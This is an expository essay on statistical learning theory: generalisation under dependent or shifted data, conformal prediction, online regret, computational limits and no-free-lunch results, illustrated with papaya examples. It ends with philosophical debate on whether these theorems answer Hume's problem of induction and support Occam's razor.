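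Shafer also notes that many machine learning test datasets fail statistical tests of exchangeability, the property that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint probability. Researchers therefore shuffle the data before applying methods that assume exchangeability. Shuffling makes the assumption true in the experiment, but people who use these methods to predict future cases can't shuffle those cases in with past ones.

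Shafer argues that the methods often work even when the distribution changes because they depend more on a stable link between features and labels than on a stable distribution. If the rainy season brings softer papayas, but a papaya of a given softness is as likely to taste good as before, a rule learned in the dry season may still predict well.

A stable link between features and labels is not always enough. Suppose papayas taste good at a softness between 40 and 80, and in the dry season softness ranges evenly from 0 to 80. A rule that predicts good taste at a softness of 40 or more then makes no errors. In the rainy season softness ranges evenly from 40 to 100. Softness determines taste as before, but the rule misclassifies the third of papayas with softness above 80.

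Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, reply that some real problems do fit the i.i.d. assumption, such as reading handwritten zip codes for the post office. They add that the theory works well enough when conditions change slowly, and that they never meant it to cover all inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg contrasts Shafer's doubts with the statistician Peter Grünwald's view that the assumption may be "quite realistic in some situations". The assumption is safest when the user does the sampling. An auditor who picks 500 of last year's insurance claims at random has i.i.d. data by design (or nearly so, if no claim can be picked twice), but the guarantee does not extend to next year's claims.

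### Examples that resemble their neighbours

Suppose the newcomer buys papayas one after another from the same stall, where neighbouring papayas come from the same delivery. *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) explains that the sample then contains less information than n independent papayas would, because someone who can partly predict the next papaya learns less by tasting it. If the dependence never fades, even an endless sample may not help. For example, the newcomer could taste ten thousand papayas from a single tree and learn the error rate on that tree but not on the whole island.

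Most theorems therefore assume that the process is stationary, meaning its probabilities don't change over time, and that its dependence on the past weakens with time. The coefficient β(a) measures how much knowledge of the past can change the probabilities of events at least a steps later. A process is β-mixing if β(a) tends to zero as a grows.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, use a method called blocking. They cut the sequence into 2μ blocks of a examples each and look at every other block. A gap of a examples separates these blocks, so they are almost independent, and treating them as exactly independent adds at most (μ − 1)β(a) to the failure probability. The same goes for the blocks in between. Each block then counts as one example. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

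L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + R_μ + √( ln(2/δ′) / 2μ ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a)

and R_μ is the Rademacher complexity of the class for μ independent examples.

For example, let β(a) = e^(−a/5) and n = 10,000. Blocks of 50 examples give μ = 100 and δ′ = 0.041 for δ = 0.05, so the last term is 13.9 percentage points. With 10,000 independent examples, it would be 1.4 points. Blocks of 25 would double μ, but the correction to δ would be 2.7, which is larger than δ itself, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. The user therefore has to know or assume how fast the dependence between examples decays.

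Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, point out that dividing the sample size by the block length is right only in the worst case, where the sequence repeats each example many times. A proof based on Hoeffding's inequality divides the sample size this way even if the examples are independent. Bernstein's inequality depends on the variance of a block's total, which is much smaller when the examples in a block are only weakly dependent. Ziemann and colleagues use this to bound the excess risk of ERM for squared loss, provided the class meets a technical condition and either is convex or contains the function that gives the true average outcome for every input. The main term of their bound doesn't depend directly on the block length, and slow mixing affects only smaller terms that vanish faster as n grows.

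### New cases from a different distribution

The gap between the dry and rainy seasons is a distribution shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that a company trains on the email of its current users and then installs for a new one. Write L_S for risk under the training distribution (the source) and L_T for risk under the new one (the target). Their bound, for every rule in the class, is

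L_T(h) ≤ L_S(h) + Δ + λ.

The distance Δ is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree under one distribution and how often under the other. The term λ is the lowest value of L_S + L_T that a single rule in the class can achieve.

The proof compares h with the rule h* that achieves λ. On the target, the risk of h is at most the risk of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most Δ higher on the target than on the source, and on the source it is at most L_S(h) + L_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

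The user can estimate Δ without new labels, because disagreement between two rules depends only on the inputs. A related distance comes from training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. This distance is smaller when the best classifier makes more errors. If the VC dimension is finite, the estimate converges at a known rate.

For the two seasons, the threshold of 40 has L_S = 0, and Δ and λ are 50 and 33 percentage points, so the bound is 83%, although the true error rate is 33%. Δ is large because the dry-season papayas below 40, which make up half of the harvest, disappear in the rainy season. Two thresholds can disagree on all of these papayas, but they have nothing to do with the errors.

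The distance can be large even when the shift does almost no harm. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* shows this with thresholds, and the same can happen with papayas. Suppose softness is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in training and from 0 to 50 afterwards, and the true threshold is 25. No range of softness is more than twice as common as before, so a threshold that misclassified 0.1% of papayas in training now misclassifies at most 0.2%. Yet Δ is again 50 points. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) also finds fast transfer in cases where such distances stay large.

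The term λ is a deeper problem, because nobody can estimate it without labels from the target. Suppose the newcomer measures the softness of rainy-season papayas but doesn't taste any. The data would look the same on another island where papayas softer than 80 also taste good, but there the threshold of 40 would make no errors and λ would be zero. Without tasting rainy-season papayas, no method can tell the two islands apart. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) cites *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) for the result that λ is unavoidable in the worst case. Reweighting the training data to resemble the new inputs can make matters worse, since it may reduce Δ while raising λ unnoticed.

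In other recent work, the learner sees labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs, and either returns a rule with a guarantee or rejects. It must accept if the two input distributions are the same. Earlier versions bounded an accepted rule's target risk by the lowest source risk in the class plus λ, plus a small ε. Here λ is the lowest sum of source and target risk for any single rule in the class, so with no shift it is twice the lowest risk. If the best rule errs on 10% of cases, the bound is therefore 30%, ignoring ε. Stavropoulos removes the first term, lowering the bound to 20%, and shows that a further conversion recovers the 10% of ordinary agnostic learning.

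A few labels from the target distribution often give a better guarantee than any of the bounds above. If the newcomer tastes 500 random rainy-season papayas, Hoeffding's inequality puts the threshold's new risk within 6.1 points of its error rate on them, with 95% confidence, whatever Δ and λ are. This guarantee fails only if the distribution changes again, which using the rule can itself cause. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network link. If operators reroute traffic in response, the predictions become wrong.

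### Conformal prediction

Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption. Papayas taken from a crate in random order are exchangeable but not independent, since each one removed changes what is left. Exchangeability is enough for conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed with others.

Suppose a hospital has a formula that predicts birth weight from ultrasound measurements, and tests it on 99 further babies. The hospital sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 400 grams. For the next baby, it reports the predicted weight plus or minus 400 grams. If the 100 babies are exchangeable, the new baby's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% probability that the error is among the 90 smallest and the interval contains the true weight.

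The argument works for any formula, though a bad one produces wide intervals. The guarantee is about whether the interval for the next baby contains its true weight, and it does not bound the risk of a rule. The 90% is an average over test groups as well as over new babies. With i.i.d. data, the share of future babies whose weights fall within the intervals built from one test group typically differs from 90% by about 3 points. The 90% also averages over kinds of babies. If a tenth of them are premature, the intervals could contain the true weight for 94% of the others and only half of the premature ones.

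Time series are usually not exchangeable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) uses blocking to derive guarantees for β-mixing data, with slack terms that depend on how quickly dependence decays over time.

### Online learning

Online learning does not assume that the data come from a distribution. In each round, the learner predicts the taste of one papaya and then tastes it. The papayas can come from anywhere, and a hostile seller may choose them. No learner can guarantee few errors under these conditions, so the guarantee instead bounds regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule in hindsight.

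For a finite class, a simple method is to give every rule a weight of 1 and, after each round, multiply it by e^(−η × loss) for some small η. The learner predicts with a rule drawn at random in proportion to the weights. After n rounds the total weight is at least e^(−η × loss of the best rule), because the best rule alone contributes that much. By the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality, each round also multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the learner's expected loss in that round. Comparing the two limits gives

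regret ≤ ln|H|/η + ηn/8,

and the best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(n ln|H|/2). With 1,000 rules and 10,000 papayas, the learner expects at most 186 more errors than the best rule, or 1.9 per 100 papayas, even if the seller knows the method and the weights (but not the random draws).

Without the assumption that examples come from a fixed distribution, some infinite classes can no longer be learned. For thresholds on softness, the seller can choose papayas by binary search, which follows an infinite Littlestone tree, and toss a coin for each taste. Any learner errs half the time on average, yet some threshold fits every answer, so the average regret after n papayas is n/2. Thresholds are therefore impossible to learn online, although they are PAC learnable from 90 papayas. For yes/no rules, a guarantee that regret grows more slowly than n exists exactly when there is a limit on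 the depth of the class's Littlestone trees.

Shafer argues more broadly that good online prediction doesn't require a background distribution. The argument draws on work with Vovk and Akimichi Takemura, in which they showed that a forecaster who states a probability of rain each day can always pass statistical tests comparing the forecasts with the outcomes, whatever the weather does. But a forecast can pass these tests without being informative, and a learner with low regret is still inaccurate if every rule in the class is bad.

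When the data are i.i.d., a regret bound implies a PAC bound. The learner goes through the sample once and picks its weights at each round before seeing the next papaya, so each papaya is a fresh test case. Its average loss over the sample is therefore close to the average risk of the rules it used. With the same 1,000 rules and 10,000 papayas, and δ = 0.05, that average risk is at most 4.6 points above L*, the same as ERM's simple bound. Before rounding, the 4.6 points are the sum of the regret (1.9) and two Hoeffding margins (1.4 each), one for the learner and one for the best rule.

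Gábor Lugosi and Gergely Neu found in 2023 that regret can bound a learner's generalisation gap even if the learner isn't an online algorithm. *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) describes the idea as a game. In round t, an imaginary player chooses a distribution over rules, and the penalty for each rule is its loss on example t minus its true risk. The player chooses before seeing the example, so the expected penalty is zero. The learner's generalisation gap equals the player's regret against the learner's final choice, divided by n, plus an average of terms with mean zero. If the player uses exponential weights, the result is a PAC-Bayes bound like McAllester's. The player would need to know the true distribution to compute the penalties, but this doesn't matter because the game never has to be played.

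Abélès and colleagues extend this to dependent data by making the player wait g rounds before seeing each example. If the dependence between examples g rounds apart decays exponentially in g, a delay of order ln n is enough, and the bound is roughly what it would be with n/g examples. If the dependence decays only like 1/g, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2).

### Too slow to learn

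Even if the data are i.i.d., a class can be learnable from few examples but not by any fast algorithm. There are at most 3^60 rules over 20 yes/no features that predict "tasty" if a papaya satisfies at least one of three lists, where each list requires some features and forbids others. If one of these rules makes no errors, about 6,900 papayas are enough to find a rule with a risk of at most 1%, with probability at least 95% (δ = 0.05). The sample size grows only linearly with the number of features.

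Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that no fast algorithm can learn these rules for every number of features if it must return a rule of the same form, unless RP = NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and RP those that a fast algorithm with random choices can solve. Their proof starts from the problem of colouring a network with three colours so that linked points always differ, which is as hard as any problem in NP. It turns a network into papayas:

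1. Introduce one feature for each point of the network.
2. For each point, add a good papaya that has every feature except that point's.
3. For each link, add a bad papaya that lacks only the features of its two ends.

A valid colouring gives one list for each colour, and that list requires the features of all points that don't have the colour. The papaya for each point satisfies the list for that point's colour. The papaya for a link satisfies no list, because the link's two ends have different colours. Conversely, any three-list rule that fits all the papayas gives a valid colouring. A learner that reliably found such rules would therefore solve the colouring problem.

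The obstacle disappears if the learner may state its rule in another form. Every three-list rule is equivalent to a set of conditions, each requiring at least one of up to three things, such as "spotted, or heavy, or not green". With 20 features there are 9,920 such conditions. The learner starts with all of them and strikes out any that a good papaya fails, which takes little time. But there are 2^9,920 possible sets of conditions, so the bound for finite classes requires about 690,000 papayas instead of 6,900.

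Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, found classes for which changing the form of the learned rule doesn't help. In a public-key cipher such as RSA, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore make any number of labelled examples by encrypting random bits, and the rule that connects each encrypted message to its bit is decryption. Fairly simple classes, including logical formulas of moderate size, contain such rules, so any fast learner for these classes that did even slightly better than guessing would break the cipher. A 2,048-bit key allows at most 2^2,048 rules, so about 142,000 examples contain enough information for a risk of at most 1%, but the learner lacks a fast way to use it.

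One result assumes that RP differs from NP, and the other assumes that problems such as breaking RSA or factoring large numbers are hard. Neither assumption has been proven, and a proof of either would also show that P differs from NP, a question still open in December 2026. If P equals NP, both obstacles disappear. A fast method of factoring would remove only the cryptographic one, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor quickly.

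Some limits don't rely on such assumptions but apply only to certain algorithms. A statistical-query algorithm uses only approximate averages of the data, as gradient descent does. Stavropoulos quotes a result for half-spaces with k features when the inputs follow a bell curve. To come within ε of the best half-space in the agnostic setting, such an algorithm needs time at least k^(c/ε²) for some constant c, so halving ε quadruples the exponent. The number of examples required grows only like k/ε². A fast algorithm can, however, get within ε of 1.1 times the lowest risk. Stavropoulos proves a similar limit, k^(c/ε), for learners that may reject when the distribution shifts. An algorithm that uses individual examples can sometimes avoid limits of this kind. For instance, statistical-query algorithms can't learn noiseless parity rules quickly, but each example is a linear equation, and a computer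 can solve the equations quickly.

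## Do these theorems justify learning from experience?

Someone who has tasted 90 papayas expects the next one to follow the same pattern. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify this expectation. Logic can't, because there is no contradiction in the next soft papaya tasting bad after all the earlier ones tasted good. Experience can't justify it without circularity, since arguing that patterns will continue because they have continued before already relies on the kind of inference in question. Philosophers call this the problem of induction.

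### Reliability as an answer to Hume

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, whose book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) brought Vapnik's theory to philosophers, replace Hume's question with one that mathematics can address, namely how often a given method of inference leads to correct conclusions. In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), they explain why they prefer this question to two familiar starting points. One is the contrast between induction and deduction, which they find misleading because logic is not a theory of what to believe. Someone who notices that their beliefs imply an absurdity may reasonably drop a belief instead of accepting the absurdity. The other is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their methods and beliefs until they fit together. People do reason this way, but there is considerable evidence that the results are fragile and unreliable.

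Learning theory offers a conditional justification for learning from experience. Given enough i.i.d. examples from any distribution, empirical risk minimization (ERM) over a class of finite VC dimension will probably return a rule whose risk is close to the lowest in the class. The proof uses no observations, so the guarantee does not itself depend on experience. But a follower of Hume can question each of its conditions. Sterkenburg notes that the i.i.d. assumption already works as a kind of assumption that nature is uniform. Even if that assumption is true, the theorem does not ensure that the class contains a good rule.

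### Methods, beliefs and truth

According to Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, learning theorists hold that justification belongs to methods, and that the beliefs those methods produce are by-products. A learning theorist therefore can't assure a traveller about to board an aircraft that there is good reason to believe the theory behind its design. The theorist can only say that aerodynamics came from a method that will eventually reach the truth, and perhaps already has.

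The word "eventually" makes the theory look weaker than it is, and the book *Reliable Reasoning* contributes to this impression. In a review of the same title, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) point out that the book claims only consistency for structural risk minimisation (SRM), while Vapnik's own case for SRM rests on a bound for the sample at hand. Consistency alone puts no limit on how badly a method does with a finite sample.

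A finite-sample bound gives the traveller a numerical limit on error. If one of 1,000 candidate rules for predicting structural failure is right in all 10,000 tests, and flights come from the same distribution as the tests, the bound for finite classes limits that rule's error to 0.1% at 95% confidence. Strevens's objection still applies, because the 95% describes how reliable the procedure is before the tests are run, not how likely the chosen rule is to be within the limit.

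In their response at the end of a symposium in the philosophy journal *Abstracta* (*Special Issue III*, 2009), Harman and Kulkarni argue that a learning method does account for one kind of evidential support. The data and the features of a new case together support the classification that the learned rule gives to that case. This reasonably describes how people use such rules, but it doesn't specify how strong the support is for a particular classification.

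Strevens also objects to the goal of finding the best rule. If 70% of papayas of a certain softness taste good, the best yes/no rule labels all of them tasty. That rule is useful but false as a description of the papayas, so even a method that converges on the best rule gives its user something they can accept only as a tool.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson make the same point by citing Vapnik's remark that someone who knows the true degree of a polynomial should often fit a lower one when data are scarce. For example, suppose a curve has a quadratic term half as large as the standard error of its estimate. Leaving the term out adds a quarter of the squared standard error to the squared error, while estimating it adds the full squared standard error on average. The straight line therefore predicts better, even though it is false.

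A rule that predicts well can also be a poor guide to action. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson observe that a learned rule might accurately predict lung cancer rates from nicotine-stained clothes but would fail after a government laundry policy, because the policy changes the distribution and the bound applies only to the old one. They also reject the book's suggestion that SRM gives us reason to think we are not brains in vats, fed with artificial experiences. A vat hypothesis makes the same predictions as the scientific hypothesis it imitates, so no measure of predictive accuracy can favour either. The argument needs extra assumptions, such as that all vat hypotheses are equally simple.

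They prefer a justification that aims at true theories, which Kelly developed. It recommends the method that reaches the truth with the fewest and earliest changes of mind. Suppose we want to know how many varieties of papaya an island grows, and rare ones may turn up at any time. Someone who always answers with the number seen so far changes the answer only when a new variety appears. Someone who has seen two and answers "three" must eventually switch to "two" if no third appears, or risk never reaching the truth. If a third appears after that switch, this person has to change the answer a second time, while the first person changes it only once. This argument for simplicity involves no noise or prediction error, but it gives no probability that the current answer is right.

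Harman and Kulkarni largely concede the point about scope. They write in Abstracta that if readers took statistical learning theory for a complete account of induction, their own exposition was at fault. They wanted to show philosophers which part of induction allows mathematical proof. That reply is fair, but it means the proofs don't cover scientific theories and causal claims, which are much of what people want induction to justify.

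### No free lunch

A sceptic can also question the class of rules. Suppose an island grows three varieties of papaya, A, B and C, each of which either always tastes good or always tastes bad, so that eight different islands are possible. The newcomer tastes A and B and must predict C. One learner, the extrapolator, predicts "good" unless A and B both tasted bad. Another, the contrarian, always predicts the opposite of the extrapolator.

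| Tastes of A, B and C | Extrapolator | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| good, good, good | right | wrong |
| good, good, bad | wrong | right |
| good, bad, good | right | wrong |
| good, bad, bad | wrong | right |
| bad, good, good | right | wrong |
| bad, good, bad | wrong | right |
| bad, bad, good | wrong | right |
| bad, bad, bad | right | wrong |

Each of the 16 possible learners is right on exactly four islands, because whatever A and B taste like, the two islands that remain possible differ only in the taste of C.

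David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that if we average over all possible targets with equal weight, every learner has the same expected error on inputs it hasn't seen. For yes/no labels, that error is 50%. The "no free lunch" theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook instead concerns the worst target for each learner.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies the theorem to cross-validation. Two scientists have the same list of learning algorithms. One uses the algorithm with the lowest cross-validation error, and the other uses the one with the highest. Each scientist's whole procedure is itself a learner, so the theorem applies to both, and neither does better on average. Nobody would choose the second procedure, but Wolpert argues that justifying the first requires an assumption about which targets are likely, and that nobody has ever written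 this assumption down.

The result depends on the weights. Suppose that on 60% of islands all three varieties taste the same, split evenly between all good and all bad, and that the other six cases share the remaining 40% equally. The extrapolator is then right 73% of the time and the contrarian 27%. Wolpert describes equal weights as a tool for proving things and doesn't claim that they are realistic. Anyone who prefers the extrapolator needs a reason to give more weight to islands where it does well.

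This is consistent with the PAC bounds, which hold for every distribution. Suppose a larger island has a million equally common varieties of papaya, and a coin toss has settled the taste of each. The best of 1,000 rules fixed in advance will then typically err on about 49.8% of papayas. With 10,000 examples, ERM still satisfies its bound, an excess risk of at most 3.7 percentage points, but an error rate close to 49.8% is hardly better than guessing. If all possible islands are weighted equally, nearly all of them are like this.

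People still disagree about what to conclude from a particular sample. Suppose one of the 1,000 rules errs on only 12% of the 10,000 examples. The PAC bound puts its risk at no more than 14.3%. Someone who gave every target equal weight would expect it to err on half of the varieties not yet tasted. Both calculations are correct. Under equal weights, a sample like this has a probability below 1 in 10^1,000, so it counts among the failures that δ allows. Wolpert considers the learning-theory calculation "backwards", because it fixes the unknown target and averages over samples, although we know the sample. This is another form of the dispute about reading δ after the sample has arrived.

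### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, make two replies. The first is that equal weights amount to assuming that learning is impossible. Under them, tasting A and B can never change the probability that C tastes good, and neither could tasting a million varieties, so no learner beats any other. Wolpert once argued that anyone who relies on a different weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask instead why anyone should accept equal weights, or any distribution over possible worlds. Averaging over all possible weightings doesn't help Wolpert either, since it treats the weightings themselves as equally likely.

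They accept the weaker conclusion of the textbook theorem, that any fixed procedure for turning data into predictions does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. Every such procedure therefore has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some patterns over others.

Their second reply is that Wolpert treats a learning algorithm as a function of the data alone, whereas ERM also takes a hypothesis class, and the user supplies a new one for each problem. The no-free-lunch result applies to ERM with any particular class, such as half-planes, but not to the general recipe. We can prove that whatever class of finite VC dimension the user supplies, ERM will probably choose a rule close to the best one in it. A learner that maximised empirical risk would have no such guarantee. Likewise, choosing the model with the fewest errors on a holdout set has a guarantee that choosing the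 one with the most errors lacks.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a model-relative justification. The theory doesn't help the user find a good class. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Sterkenburg quotes, argued in 1999 that if a small set of rules happens "by good fortune" to include one that fits the data closely, we can trust that rule, but the theorems don't tell us which set to pick.

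The theorems don't answer Hume if an answer must justify learning from experience without any assumptions. Sterkenburg sides with a tradition in the philosophy of science, running from Charles Peirce to Isaac Levi and Bas van Fraassen, that gives up that demand. In this tradition, inquiry always begins with beliefs that nobody currently doubts seriously, and the useful question is how to improve them. The theorems fit this view well because they show how to find a good rule within a class that someone already believes in. The gap bound also makes it possible to detect a bad class from the data, though it doesn't show what to use instead.

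### Simplicity as a means to an end

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer simple hypotheses, and textbooks often cite learning theory in its support. A direct argument would be that simple rules are more likely to be accurate, and the no-free-lunch results block it, because for every problem where the simpler rule does better there is another where it does worse. Sterkenburg defends a more modest argument, which starts from what the learner wants:

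1. The learner faces a classification problem that fits the framework, and already knows or assumes something about it.
2. The learner wants a method that is reliable relative to that knowledge, meaning that it has a PAC guarantee for the class that expresses the knowledge.
3. By the fundamental theorem, such a method exists only if the class has a finite VC dimension.
4. The guarantee gets tighter as the VC dimension d gets smaller. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the quantity √((d + ln(1/δ))/n), which sets the size of the margin up to a constant, is 2.4 points for straight lines (d = 3) and 3.6 points for cubic curves (d = 10).
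5. So the learner has a reason to express the knowledge in a class with as small a VC dimension as the knowledge allows.

No step depends on the world being simple. The last clause of step 5 is essential because a class with a single rule has d = 0 and the tightest guarantee, yet a learner who uses it learns nothing. The learner's knowledge of papayas is a reason to choose a richer class, but the theorem's guarantee is tighter when d is smaller.

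One objection is that a small class may contain very complicated rules. Judea Pearl noticed in 1978 that only the number of rules matters in such arguments, so any other set of the same size would do equally well. Shalizi makes the same point with a short list of enormously long programs. Sterkenburg grants this and concludes that the argument is about the simplicity of classes, not of rules. He adds that the simplicity of a single rule isn't well defined, since a rule with a short description in one language has a long one in another. The VC dimension of a class doesn't depend on the language used to describe its rules. Class size is still somewhat linked to ordinary simplicity, because few rules have short descriptions in any given language, so a class of short rules is always small.

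That reply gives up much of what people have meant by Occam's razor. Strevens offers Newton's theory of gravity as a model of simplicity, since a few laws explain a vast range of motions. But the theory can accommodate many awkward observations if astronomers are allowed to assume unseen bodies. They explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by positing Neptune, which exists, and those in the orbit of Mercury by positing Vulcan, which doesn't. Strevens suggests that the theory is both flexible and simple because it applies to all matter. If so, the simplicity scientists admire in Newton's theory is not a low VC dimension.

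A follow-up paper by Sterkenburg extends the argument to regularisation, which trades fit against simplicity. The original argument would rule out the class of all polynomial curves because its VC dimension is infinite. Structural risk minimisation (SRM) still has a weaker guarantee for that class, but the learner must give up some fit for simplicity to get it.

The obvious objection is that the list is arbitrary. The philosopher John Norton argues that a preference for the earlier classes helps only if the facts of the case happen to favour them, in which case the success is due to those facts and not to simplicity. Sterkenburg replies by calculating how much a learner loses by guessing wrong. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, again leaving out constants. ERM on the largest class has a margin of 10.1 points.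 With SRM, the margin falls to 5.7 points if the best rule lies in the 25th class, and rises only to 10.4 points if it lies only in the last.

The gap bound also helps if the guess is bad. A poor fit from an early class shows that the class is poor, and if SRM picks a rule from far down the list, the list was probably unsuitable. In both cases Sterkenburg advises designing a new class or list. He doesn't account for the fresh examples that a class designed after seeing the sample needs before the guarantee applies to it. The calculation is also the same for any list whose classes have these dimensions, however strange the rules at the front, so it gives a reason to penalise capacity in some order but no reason to put straight lines before wavy ones.

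Modern neural networks are a harder case for these arguments. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues defended the design of a network for reading handwritten digits on the ground that fewer free parameters meant a smaller VC dimension and better generalisation. Today's networks come from enormous classes, so the advice to keep the class small hardly applies to them. Sterkenburg's second argument covers explicit penalties, but he makes no claim about techniques such as stopping training early. He also acknowledges that very large networks can predict well with no regularisation at all, as did the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained on the true labels. His argument shows how to obtain one kind of guarantee, but it doesn't show that every successful learner must work that way.

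### Popper's falsifiability and the sine curves

The philosopher Karl Popper also valued simple theories without claiming that they are more probable. In 1934 he equated simplicity with falsifiability, the ease with which observations could contradict a theory. One of his measures is the largest number k such that no k observations can contradict the theory. The VC dimension is similar, but it requires only that *some* set of inputs of that size can be fit under every labeling, while Popper's measure requires this of *every* set.

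For half-planes, Popper's number and the VC dimension are close. Three papayas on a line can refute the class, so Popper's number is 2, while the VC dimension is 3. With k features, Popper's number is still 2, because any space contains three points on a line, but the VC dimension rises to k + 1. Learning requires more examples as the VC dimension rises, so Harman and Kulkarni conclude that the VC dimension is the more important quantity.

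Popper's idea of simplicity differs most from VC dimension for the sine rules, which predict "tasty" when sin(αx) is positive. Popper thought of sine curves as simple, and he often counted adjustable parameters, of which this class has one. The class is also easy to falsify by his own measure, because four observations can refute it. Suppose that papayas with measurements 1, 2, 3 and 4 taste good, good, bad and good. The first three tastes require α to lie between π/3 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π. For any such α, sin(4α) is negative, so the rule wrongly predicts that the fourth papaya tastes bad. Yet the class has infinite VC dimension, because papayas with measurements 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on can never refute it, however many there are and however they taste.

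Schölkopf (2013) suggests in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension* that the two measures suit different activities. A scientist trying to falsify a theory actively looks for the observation most likely to refute it, and so would go straight to the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 4. A PAC learner takes whatever examples the distribution supplies, and on some islands those four measurements never occur together. Popper denied that passing severe tests makes a theory more probable, so he had little to offer on how far to trust its next prediction. A bound on risk addresses that question, at least for cases drawn in the same way as those already seen.
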